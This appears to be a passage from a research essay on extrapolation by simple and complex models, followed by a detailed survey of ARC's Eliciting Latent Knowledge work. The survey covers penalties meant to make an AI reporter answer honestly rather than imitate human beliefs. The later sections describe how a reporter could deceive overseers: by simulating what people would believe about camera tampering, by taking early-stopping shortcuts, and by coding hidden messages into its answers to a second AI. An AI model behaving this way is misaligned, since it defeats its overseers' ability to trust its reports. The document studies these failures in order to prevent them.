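Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplifying helps when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and hurts when they are wrong. Norton goes further and denies any universal principle of parsimony. He thinks that when simplicity is a good guide, it stands in for background facts about the subject. If he is right, its value outside the training range should depend on those facts. A pendulum is a convenient test because we know the relevant facts about it.

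### A pendulum swung too far

According to the textbook rule, a pendulum of length L takes the same time for every swing, wide or narrow. This time, the period, is

T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

where g is the strength of gravity. The full equation for a frictionless pendulum at angle θ is

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. The textbook rule comes from replacing sin θ with θ. At 10 degrees this makes the pull back towards the centre 0.5% too strong, but at 90 degrees it makes it 57% too strong, and too strong a pull gives too short a period. Solving the full equation gives

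T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …),

where θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing, in radians. At 10 degrees the rule is only 0.2% low. At 90 degrees the true period is 18% longer than the rule gives, which makes the rule 15% low.

Suppose someone who knows no physics times pendulum swings of 2, 6 and 10 degrees and draws a parabola through the three results. If the timings are perfect, the parabola's prediction for a 90-degree swing is only 2% low, because it includes the effect of amplitude that the textbook rule leaves out.

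But suppose the timing at 6 degrees is 0.1% too long, an error of a fifth of a second over a hundred two-second swings. The parabola still gives every period between 2 and 10 degrees to within about 0.1%, but its prediction at 90 degrees is 39% too low. That prediction is 210 times the timing at 2 degrees, minus 440 times the timing at 6 degrees, plus 231 times the timing at 10 degrees, so the error at 6 degrees is multiplied by 440.

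A straight line through the timings at 2 and 10 degrees, extended to 90 degrees, would multiply an error in either timing by at most 11. Simple models usually magnify noise less, which is the sound part of the claim that they extrapolate better. But their predictions can still be wrong. Even with perfect timings, the line is 14% too low at 90 degrees because it has no curvature.

A wider swing is not the only possible change. The table gives the errors in each predicted period, including one for a pendulum four times as long:

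| Prediction | Textbook rule | Parabola, perfect timings | Parabola, one slip | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-degree swing | 0.07% low | exact | 0.1% high | exact |
| 90-degree swing | 15% low | 2% low | 39% low | exact |
| 6-degree swing, four times the length | 0.07% low | 50% low | 50% low | exact |

The well-fitted parabola predicts the period more accurately than the textbook rule when the swing gets wider, but less accurately when the pendulum gets longer. This is because the parabola was fitted at a single length and, unlike the rule, does not include length as a variable. The full equation does best throughout because it is the law that a frictionless pendulum obeys. It fails in thick syrup, where it still gives a period although the bob creeps to the bottom and never completes a swing.

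Akaike's criterion doesn't favor either the full equation or the rule as simpler. Once we know the length and the strength of gravity, neither has any adjustable numbers, so the criterion compares only how well they fit. A few dozen small swings timed to within 1% wouldn't show which fits better, because their predictions for small swings differ by at most 0.2%.

A physicist would still know which one to use at 90 degrees, because she knows that the rule depends on replacing sin θ with θ. Comprehensibility doesn't make the rule more accurate, but it lets her see in advance where the rule will fail, which she couldn't have learned from the parabola's three coefficients.

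### Readable formulas against black boxes

People often don't know the law behind real data, and a readable formula may be only an approximation. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) tested such formulas on nine datasets. Six concerned materials and chemicals, with targets such as the melting temperatures of compounds and the strength of concrete. The other three concerned fish weight, airfoil noise and the number of rings in abalone shells.

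For each test, a computer generated 500,000 candidate formulas by picking between two and five variables, often raised to some power, and multiplying them together. It kept the one that correlated best with the target on a separate set of data, and then fitted a straight line to it. One of the formulas for the strength of concrete was

√cement × age^(1/4) / (√fine aggregate × water^(3/2)).

The competitors were two black boxes that used all the original variables. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 units.

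The researchers tested interpolation by holding out cases at random, and extrapolation by sorting similar cases into clusters and holding out whole clusters, so that the test cases differed from anything in training. They ran each test ten times per dataset. They divided every error by the spread of the true values, so an error of 0 is perfect and 1 is about what always guessing the average would give.

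| Test | Median error, readable formula | Median error, black boxes | Black box more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% of comparisons |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% of comparisons |

The formulas almost matched the black boxes, but mainly because the black boxes got so much worse. An error of 0.77 is not much better than guessing the average. Muckley and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the trade-off between performance and interpretability, especially for extrapolation. That seems right for small scientific datasets like these, but it is a weaker claim than saying that readable models extrapolate better. In these results, the readable models did slightly worse.

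The formulas almost always predicted best on two datasets, one of fish weights and one of the heat capacities of organic molecules. In both, the search typically found a formula that accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the target. This fits the pendulum example, where the model that had learned the law predicted best.

The comparison may also have favoured the formulas. The black boxes ran on default settings because tuning a model for interpolation can harm its extrapolation. In the extrapolation tests, the search chose the formula using data from clusters separate from the training clusters, so it could pick one that worked outside them. The black boxes had no such help. Choosing the best of 500,000 formulas also allows more flexibility than the two coefficients of a straight line suggest. Using separate data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a search that large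 can also find formulas that fit those data by chance.

People can also read a formula without understanding it. One of the formulas for the band gap (an electronic property) of certain crystals included the fourth power of an average electron count, multiplied by the cube of a ratio of three other averages. The search put no constraint on physical units, and this formula accounted for only 39% of the variation. The experiment therefore tested short formulas, and we can't infer from it how well a model would do if people could explain why it works.

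### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion is a cleaner test because we know the law exactly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, discussed earlier, describes a network with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network implied a nonsensical law of gravity, but its forecasts for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

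Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They searched for a formula that matched its predictions on five separate samples of solar systems and got five different laws. In one of them, the force depended only on

cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the distance between the sun and the planet made no difference. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions on every sample.

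Disagreement between samples is informative even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. A true law should come out the same in every sample, so someone who found a different law in each of five samples would have no reason to trust any of them in a sixth.

Vafa and colleagues found an example of this in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the mistaken board still allowed the same moves as the real one. Training on next moves does little to preserve distinctions that don't affect the next move, though they may matter a great deal for other purposes.

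This evidence bears on extrapolation only indirectly. The main change between training and testing was the task, which went from predicting positions to predicting forces. The new solar systems came from the same simulated range as the old ones, and Vafa and colleagues didn't show that the forecasts fail on new kinds of orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* explains part of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unordered labels, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Giving the network continuous coordinates fixed this problem, but small errors then built up from one step to the next, and predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the inputs during training made the forecasts much more stable.

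The repaired network still didn't learn Newton's law when given the last 100 positions. It learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. A linear readout of its internal state recovered the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the readout recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well (about 0.9).

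The network that fitted ellipses also made better forecasts, because a curve fitted to many past positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore have rejected the one with the more fundamental physics.

The paper speculates that this advantage disappears in new conditions, but its experiments don't test this. The idea is plausible. For example, if a probe in a circular orbit around the sun fires its engine and increases its speed by half, it will escape along an open curve, which no ellipse fits. A model that calculates forces from the last two positions needs only two positions after the engine stops to predict the new path, whereas a model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 will keep using positions from the old orbit.

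The researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's law, the current and previous positions determine the next. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know how short to make the window, and choosing by accuracy on familiar data would have led them to a longer one.

### Physics built in, and the case for large models

Several projects from 2026 try to improve extrapolation by building general physical principles into a world model and letting it learn the rest. *DreamSAC* (2026) starts from the view that learned world models interpolate very well but fail when physical properties take new values, because they learn correlations instead of the underlying rules. Its world model is based on a Hamiltonian, a function that determines how a system moves and usually equals its total energy. An agent also earns a bonus for actions that test its understanding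 of conservation laws, so it collects more informative data. In three-dimensional simulations, the combined system did significantly better than leading alternatives on tasks that required extrapolation. Since both the model and its training data differed from those of the alternatives, this comparison can't show how much the simpler physics contributed on its own.

In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, Wang (2026) asks how much structure people have to supply. His model derives motion from a learned energy function. Friction can remove energy but never add it, and the designer specifies which part of the system each adjustable physical parameter affects. The model learns the particular law from data. On a parameter change held out of training, it predicted the result 2 to 17 times better than a fully trained linear model, which was simpler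 but couldn't capture the curve in the true relationship.

Wang also changed parameters whose effects he had not specified, and the model's errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions. Versions that included the missing specification succeeded. Like the parabola that had no term for the pendulum's length, the model couldn't respond correctly to a change it had no way to represent. People who understood its structure could at least have predicted which changes would make it fail.

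A model can also infer what has changed. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) condenses a sample of interactions from the current environment into a single token that describes the physics there, and gives that token to a world model. Similarly, someone who took a pendulum to the Moon could time a few small swings, calculate the strength of gravity, and then use the full equation for wide swings.

These designs all rely on someone knowing which principles to build in or what kind of thing might vary. The case for large, flexible models is strongest where nobody knows this. Dubova and colleagues cite protein structure prediction and climate forecasting as successes for very complex models, and conclude that such models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. A model that is too simple may not be able to represent the true process, however much data it gets. A more flexible model is less likely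 to have this problem, other things being equal.

They also warn that finance, engineering and computer science often rely on complex models and overlook simpler ones that would be more accurate and robust. Not all of their examples support using models that nobody understands. A climate model combines many hypotheses about how the climate works, so it can be extremely complex even though scientists chose its parts and can discuss them one by one. Its success is evidence against requiring a model to have few parts, but not against requiring parts that people understand.

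### When the predictor knows more than we do

In the orbit experiments, the researchers already knew the true law, so they could choose the right variables, recognise a nonsensical formula and tell when a network had found the correct one. People with a predictor far beyond human ability might be like someone who knows only the textbook pendulum rule. The predictor might have found the full equation, in which case its forecasts will stay accurate in many conditions where human forecasts fail. Or it might have an extremely accurate approximation, like a better parabola, which would do just as well on familiar cases but could fail badly elsewhere.

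The experiments show that accuracy in familiar conditions doesn't distinguish these two possibilities, but they don't show which is more likely for a much larger system. The orbit network learned only to continue sequences of positions. If a system also had to predict tides, spacecraft and falling objects, learning one law might be easier than learning a separate rule for each. That is a reason to expect broader training to help, but the orbit studies didn't test it. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show whether it would help either, because it applies to agents that are already robustly capable and doesn't show that training will produce such agents.

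The results also bear on the argument for using people's judgements as the prior. These judgements are most useful when people know what stays the same as conditions change, as a physicist does when she takes a pendulum to the Moon. When they don't know this, a human prior could lead them to trust the textbook rule at 90 degrees.

The owner of the vault could test her predictor's forecasts more directly by changing the lighting, replacing an actuator or rearranging the room, and then comparing the forecasts with what the camera shows. She could test a simpler model the same way and see which did better without understanding either. But she can only test changes she thinks of, and these would not include the unknown transistor effect in the earlier example.

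## Which reporter training favours, and designs meant to change that

A predictor that is accurate in every situation is still of little use to the vault's owner if its reporter is a human simulator. A human simulator and an honest reporter fit clean labels equally well, so which one training produces depends on other factors. In 2021 Christiano compared the length of description each reporter needs, because many training methods favour functions with short descriptions.

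### What each reporter has to specify

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down. If training favours short descriptions as strongly as a random draw of bits does, a reporter that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times more likely to be the one training produces.

Both reporters use the AI's world model W′, which the predictor has already learned, and both need the function Answer, which turns beliefs in human terms into plain language. The direct translator also has to specify the correspondence c between W′ and the human's model W, whereas the human simulator has to specify W itself. Which reporter is simpler therefore depends on whether c or W takes longer to specify.

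At first sight, c should be shorter than W. Christiano and colleagues point out that W contains every human concept and all the relationships between them, while c only has to define each concept in the AI's terms.

Christiano's own comparison was less encouraging, because c, W and W′ overlap. Given W′ and c, one can largely reconstruct W by translating the AI's account of the world into human terms. Given only W′, one can still write W down more briefly than usual, since the two models have to agree about most of what the camera shows. So c and W are two ways of encoding the human's model. People acquired that model, roughly speaking, by searching for simple accounts that fitted their experience, so writing it down directly should take close to the minimum number of bits. There is no particular reason why encoding it through c should be as short. Christiano thought it very plausible that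 the human simulator was simpler, but said that the argument didn't feel solid and that c might save as many bits as it uses.

The simulator may not even need to contain all of W. A predictor that forecasts footage of people has to model how they think, and the reporter might reuse that part. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a note from a week's work with Christiano, argues that the system has to learn both world models, one to predict and the other to understand questions in human terms. A reporter that works from the observations then needs very few extra bits. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on a simulator that models people from scratch. If W were shorter than c, training would still favour that simulator even if a designer stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people.

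### When the translator becomes the longer one

Invented numbers show how the predictor's size could matter. Suppose the human simulator always takes a million bits, because the human's model doesn't change when the predictor grows, and the direct translator takes 0.1% of the predictor's size, because a larger model takes more explaining.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
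|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits | 100,000 bits | 1 million bits | Direct translator |
| 1 billion bits | 1 million bits | 1 million bits | Neither |
| 10 billion bits | 10 million bits | 1 million bits | Human simulator |

Once the predictor exceeds a billion bits, training that favours short descriptions produces the simulator instead of the honest reporter. An experiment on small predictors would therefore give a misleadingly good result. If the simulator could reuse enough of the predictor to need just 10,000 bits of its own, the crossover would come at only 10 million bits.

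Nobody has measured how hard either task is, and the assumption that translation keeps getting harder is open to doubt. Christiano and colleagues defend it with the example of a predictor that reasons about physics at ever lower levels, first rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. With each step down, a reporter that counts the people in a room has to translate across more levels. They admit that this isn't particularly realistic, and that it can't continue indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity.

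A predictor can also grow by learning about more subjects, such as the weather in Peru, which needn't make the diamond any harder to find. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about messy networks, in which most parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. A method that fails once a tidy model passes a billion parameters might work in a messy network until it reaches a trillion. Where a concept is a natural latent, better predictors may keep it. If the number of bits needed for translation levelled off at 500,000, the direct translator would be the shorter reporter at every predictor size.

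It is also doubtful that the simulator needs only a fixed amount of resources. The person it imitates has AI assistants, and in *ELK prize results* (2022) the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that it has in mind the limit of a process in which AI helps people train better AI, which then helps them in turn. ARC grants that a reporter might need too much time or too many bits to imitate a person with this much help, or that the reporter's answers might be right. But ARC wants a method that works for every possible predictor, so either claim would need an argument.

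### A world with very short laws

The Game of Life, the grid world introduced earlier, is an exact case in which translation takes more bits than either model. A predictor needs only the starting position and a very short set of rules: at each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

People in this world see only a cell count for each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They recognise the Game of Life's glider, a five-cell object that drifts diagonally, as well as stable regions, active regions that grow and shrink at random, and a few other small objects that behave regularly. An active region emits a glider on 2% of steps.

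To find gliders in the predictor's grid, a direct translator must store a five-cell pattern, which takes hardly any space. But suppose people also have a word for an object that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Its pattern could take up to a million bits, unless some regularity allows a shorter description. The human rule for this object might be no longer than the rule for a glider ("it moves diagonally"). Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator's length therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object, while that of the human rules grows more slowly. The same goes for computing time, because the translator has to check every cell.

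The human simulator's mistakes can be serious even here. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a hypothetical case in which people send a glider through an area to learn whether it contains live cells. They protect the glider's path with thick walls of unchanging cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into a constantly changing pattern with a steady cell count, so it still looks like a wall from outside. The human simulator reports that the wall is intact, although the pattern can deflect the glider and spoil the result.

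The example has a weakness as a guide to real predictors. In that note, people watch an area of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells and see one frame every 10⁸ steps. A predictor that updated every cell would need 10²⁸ updates per frame, which is more computation than anyone could run. A real predictor would need shortcuts. The most obvious one is to keep track of common objects, and a predictor that did this would already contain part of the translation.

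### Penalties on length and computing time

Christiano and colleagues tried to change the outcome by adding a penalty to the reporter's training. Training then minimises

L + λR,

where L measures how badly the reporter answers the labelled questions, R is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With clean labels L is the same for both reporters, so the one with the smaller R wins. They looked for an R that would always be smaller for the direct translator, whatever the predictor was like.

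They began with complexity, measured roughly by the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. Favouring the simpler reporter again comes down to comparing c with W, and it fails if the predictor is large enough. Training a separate reporter for a single narrow question, such as where the diamond is, helps the translator, which then has to define only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human's model to answer anything well. If this cut the translator's complexity in the invented example a hundredfold and left the simulator's unchanged, there would still be a crossover, but at 100 billion bits instead of 1 billion.

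A penalty on computing time looks better. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer which hidden facts would explain the footage, across almost the whole of the human's model. The predictor has already done its own version of this work, so the direct translator can look up the result, and a larger predictor leaves more work to reuse.

But looking things up also takes time. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the human idea of "diamond in the vault" depends on one in every million of them. The translator must read ten million nodes, so a simulator that does its inference in a million steps is faster. Only the number of nodes comes from Christiano and colleagues. Human inference can be far harder than this, as with the encrypted message mentioned earlier, but that doesn't favour the translator if it can't answer the question either.

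One needs a set of questions that are very hard to answer from the footage, that the predictor must have solved anyway, and that people can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to construct such a set, but they couldn't rule it out, and they said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. The counterexample assumes that nobody can think of questions hard enough to slow the simulator down.

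### Penalties for reading the end of the computation

The predictor produces its forecast footage last. A human simulator has to read that footage, whereas a direct translator can read what the predictor computed about the diamond earlier. So R could be the total computation needed to produce every internal value that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If R left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without increasing R.

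Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen tears. The direct translator can answer "no diamond" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out the tear, because the owner's conclusion depends on it.

The predictor can also determine what the owner will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After 30% of its computation, the predictor has determined that the owner will suspect nothing, and after 50%, that the theft takes place. A simulator that reads the finished footage needs 100% of the computation, and the direct translator needs 50%. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either what is true or what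 the owner will believe needs only 30%, and it answers that the diamond is safe.

Such a reporter never stops later than the direct translator. The truth and the owner's belief are the same in training, so stopping early doesn't make it less accurate there. If the owner's belief is settled first in even a few training cases, the penalty favours the dishonest shortcut. This assumption is weaker than the ones about size, since it requires only a careful thief. The penalty still rules out the plain human simulator in cases like the torn screen, and the shortcut has to be able to recognise the truth as well as the belief. Christiano and colleagues took this as a sign of progress.

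Others suggested variations in a contest that ARC ran in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Prizes went to proposals that seemed to survive all the existing counterexamples, so ARC had to assume something new about the world to construct a counterexample to them.

Several entrants proposed restricting what the reporter could read. One restriction would let the reporter use only a small fixed set of the predictor's internal values for each question. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in a private language, in the order it learned them, and then no fixed place would hold the answer. Another approach would train many reporters, each on a random part of the predictor's state, in the hope that some parts contain the truth about the diamond but not enough information to imitate the owner. This fails if imitation needs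 so much less information than translation that almost every part sufficient for translation is also sufficient for imitation.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed compressing the predictor's state instead, keeping enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct what the owner will see. But people's conclusions make a very compact summary, since they leave out everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that any system could produce such a summary with a reasonable amount of computation, because the simplest method has to go through every possible world. It counted the assumption that a system could do so as a further pessimistic one, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

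### Making the reporter help to describe the predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it checks whether node 38 equals node 187 to answer questions about the diamond, it will produce gibberish for a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that grows with the number of different predictors for which a reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the forecasts.

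Nobody can count all those predictors, so they estimate the number by searching for the simplest alternative predictor that works with the reporter. In terms of description length, the penalty is

R = reporter + (actual predictor − simplest alternative).

The bracket is small when the reporter fits only predictors about as complex as the real one. The justification given is that someone who knows the human's model, and how the AI's model corresponds to it, already knows a lot about the AI's model. The bits used to specify c can then also describe part of the predictor.

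In an invented example, a translator takes 5 million bits, a simulator takes 1 million, and the actual predictor takes 10 million. The simplest alternative predictor that works with the translator takes 6 million bits, and the simplest that works with the simulator takes 100,000. The first column below gives the totals for these figures, and the second gives the totals when the actual predictor takes only 200,000 bits.

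| Reporter | Penalty, 10-million-bit predictor | Penalty, 200,000-bit predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 5 + 4 = 9 million | At least 5 million |
| Human simulator | 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 million | At most 1.2 million |
| Simulator that also memorises the predictor | 1 + 10 = 11 million | 1.2 million |

With the long predictor, training favours the honest reporter, although it is five times as long as the simulator. The last row shows Christiano and colleagues' counterexample. A simulator could contain a description of the predictor it expects and give nonsensical answers with any other. It would then work with only one predictor and avoid the part of the penalty in brackets. The description would add too much length to the simulator if the predictor is long, but little if it is short.

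So this counterexample needs a predictor that is short to describe but hard to translate, as when the simple laws of the Game of Life govern objects made of a million cells. If translation always took 0.1% of the predictor's length, as in the earlier illustration, a short predictor would be easy to translate and the counterexample would fail. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this combination among the features that a winning design had to handle, and suggests that simple physical laws, or simple rules of thought that apply very widely, might produce it.

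A real predictor also has to know what kinds of things the world contains at the start, including people, and it's hard to see how that knowledge could be described briefly. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would fix the design. Both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both help equally with the part of the predictor that concerns people. The translator would have to gain its advantage from the rest. But the researchers considered the question open, and they still had real hopes for the approach when the predictor is far more complex than the reporter, which they thought was usually the case.

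Two contest entries tried to strengthen the penalty by extending it to any reporter that is easy to *adapt* to other predictors. Others wanted to penalise a reporter if its inner workings helped predict human behaviour. Both ideas assume that a human simulator has a recognisable form. According to the Alignment Research Center, a simulator could be shorter and faster than a translator even if its parts were too scrambled for anyone to reuse.

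### Rewarding answers that help a second AI

When two forecasts have identical footage but only one involves a theft, a human simulator gives the same answers to both and a direct translator doesn't. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's state only to pick at random among the stories that fit the footage.

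Because random variation isn't useful to anyone, the most popular of the winning designs rewards the reporter according to how well a second AI performs some task using its answers. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's internal values. In others, it is to forecast later observations, or to protect the sensors or tamper with them. Honest answers should help because they summarise the situation simply. The second AI's computing power is limited so that it can't use answers that carry the same information in a form too complicated for it to decode.

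But a reporter can pass on information without saying anything true. It can encode a message in its wording, or in its answers to questions the owner can't check. If tampering occurs in 2% of the forecasts, an honest yes-or-no answer about tampering carries about 0.14 bits of information on average, because it is nearly always "no". A yes or no that follows a private convention can carry a full bit, so the second AI may learn more from coded answers than from honest ones.

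Entrants proposed to prevent this by stripping out differences in wording, asking questions with few possible answers, and requiring all the answers to fit together. Requiring consistency makes a code much harder to use, since the reporter can no longer invent each answer separately. To defeat these versions, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to assume that the human picture of events still contains details that the footage doesn't settle and that a reporter can choose freely and easily. Its simplest example is what is happening on the far side of the moon. A designer could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is plausible, many relevant details are just as unsettled, including whether any tampering took place. ARC acknowledged that its assumption was a substantive additional pessimistic one and that a code of this kind may not be feasible.

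The human simulator does particularly well when training rewards answers that are useful to a *person*, for example in forecasting later footage. It already has access to all the forecast footage, and it describes a world that behaves as people expect, so a person who reasons from its description will forecast correctly.

In another design, the predictor hands part of its work to a second AI. It translates its current state into human terms, the second AI reasons from there using the human's model, and the predictor takes back the result. Imitating the owner would save the predictor no work, because it would have to do the human-style reasoning itself before handing anything over. An honest translation could save it some. But it might save even more by describing an imaginary situation that makes the second AI do some unrelated calculation the predictor needs. As with the code, the more useful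 description could then have almost nothing to do with the vault.

### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

In the invented example, training favours the honest reporter while the predictor is small. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed starting with a small predictor. Their approach trains a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each a little more capable than the last, with corresponding reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N. The penalty applies only to the change from one reporter to the next.

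Suppose a predictor is 5 billion bits long, its direct translator takes 5 million bits, and a simulator takes 1 million. A penalty on the reporter's total length would favour the simulator. But if the previous reporter was a direct translator, updating it for a predictor of 5.1 billion bits adds only 100,000 bits, while replacing it with a simulator takes up to a million. The reporter should therefore stay honest well past the predictor size at which the simulator becomes shorter. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so.

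The argument requires translation to change gradually, and it might not. A predictor might describe the Game of Life cell by cell. To follow a glider for 400 steps across a patch of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, it would perform 400 million cell updates. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a later predictor might instead keep a list of gliders and add 100 to each coordinate. The first reporter found gliders by looking for a pattern of live cells. That method finds nothing in the new description, which has no cells, and there is no obvious halfway point between a grid and a list.

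The predictor can make this switch smoothly. It might run both descriptions and average the forecasts, giving the glider-based one a weight of 1% at first. But the honest reporter needs a complete second translator straight away. If that takes 3 million bits and a human simulator for the new description takes 1 million, adding the simulator incurs the smaller penalty. The simulator affects the answers very little at first, but more of them come from it as later predictors rely more on the new description. No single step looks like a change from honesty to dishonesty. Whether the resulting reporter answers honestly could then depend on how the predictor happens to store a fact.

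The Game of Life illustrates the jump to a new description better than the danger of that jump. Gliders resemble the objects that people in this world already talk about, so a list of them is easier to translate than a grid of cells. The jump is harmful only if translating the new description is also harder than imitating people. ARC considers one way to avoid the harm. If the predictor uses gliders for quiet regions and cells where it needs more detail, it learns its own translation between the two descriptions, which the reporter could reuse. ARC replies that one can assume the predictor gains more by using the same bits to improve the new description. That is possible, but it is another pessimistic assumption, because a translation would help the predictor handle the borders between such regions.

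A different kind of sequence keeps the predictor fixed and improves the evaluator. Developers train the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful people, H(1), H(2), …, H(N), and hope that it generalises to the truth. But it could just as well learn to imitate some H(M) with M greater than N, who is more careful than any evaluator in training but can still be fooled. Tagging each judgement with its evaluator's number doesn't help much, because the reporter may learn how the judgements depend on that number, and nothing in training shows what it should do with a number above N.

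### Combining the designs

A real predictor may lack some of the features that these counterexamples rely on. Christiano and colleagues ended their report fairly hopeful, saying it was no longer clear that the problem had any fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

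They also hoped to combine the penalties with imitative generalisation, and thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work. The shortcut that defeats the penalty on late-computed values must still be able to recognise a theft, so it contains something like a direct translator along with a bad rule for when to stop. If people with AI assistance searched for the pieces of such a reporter, instead of training it whole by gradient descent, they might get the translator as a separate piece and discard the bad rule. The search would also have to find pieces that people can use, which may take more resources than ordinary training.

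Another hope was to shorten the translator itself. If the predictor reasons about quarks, one might define a diamond as whatever arrangement of quarks is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and then search for an arrangement that fits. A few such facts may be enough to single out diamonds, so the translator would not need to contain the full definition. This would help most when the predictor has a short description, which is where the penalty for working with many predictors fails. But the search might return "whatever people would call a diamond", which fits the same facts, and the proposal has no way to exclude that result.

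Christiano and colleagues were most excited by their vaguest approach, which would examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator and a human simulator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. If a direct translator reports that the diamond is there at 12:10 and still there at 12:11, the answers agree because the predictor represents a diamond that stays put. A human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that would make sense to people. A method that could trace such reasons might penalise the human simulator, but the researchers had no satisfactory definition of a reason.

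Someone who had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice could still use these penalties without relying on any one of them. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that passes training and then fails is most likely to fail by saying what people would say, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it, and one honest reporter in a large collection would be enough. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for differing from each other. Christiano and colleagues also expected the whole approach to fail for AI systems that learn or plan internally, unless further research solved that problem.

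In a later ARC paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general account of heuristic arguments, which explain why a quantity probably has a certain value without proving it. Such arguments treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC hoped to use these explanations to notice when the camera shows a diamond for a different reason than it did in training. The owner would need only a warning that the usual reason no longer applied, not a translation of the new one. But this requires a good explanation of a large network's behaviour in ordinary cases, which is also a hard problem.

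ARC suspected early on that better data would not be enough and that a solution would probably have to examine the network's structure. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem supports this, since it applies even when every training label is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out penalties on a reporter's length, its computing time or the values it reads, because these favour some equally accurate reporters over others. But it also doesn't show that any of these penalties selects the honest reporter.

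## Proposed tests of whether honest answers extend to cases humans cannot check

An owner who has trained a reporter, with or without such penalties, will want to check that it is honest before she relies on it. She needs test cases in which she knows the truth and the labellers would get it wrong, because a human simulator also answers correctly when the labellers would be right. But she is most worried about cases in which nobody knows the truth. So she has to test on easier cases, such as those that are hard only for the labellers, and assume that the result carries over.

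### Harder cases with a known answer

In the most direct test, developers train the reporter only on cases that the labellers found easy. They then compare its answers on harder cases, where the labellers would be unsure or wrong, with answers from another source.

The source might be a trusted operator who did the tampering, a later event such as the screen tearing, or someone who walks into the vault and looks. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers who had never observed the planet worked out where it should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree.

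*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models that avoid or misstate certain facts. Its reference is GPT-4.1 Mini, an uncensored model that scored 94% for honesty on the test questions, compared with about 43% for the censored Qwen3-32B. Even so, 3.9% of the reference model's responses contained lies.

A pass shows that the reporter doesn't just copy labellers who lacked the outside source, but it might still copy someone who had it. If the source is a person who inspects the vault, a reporter that gives the answer an inspector would reach will always pass, but it will answer wrongly when a theft would fool an inspector.

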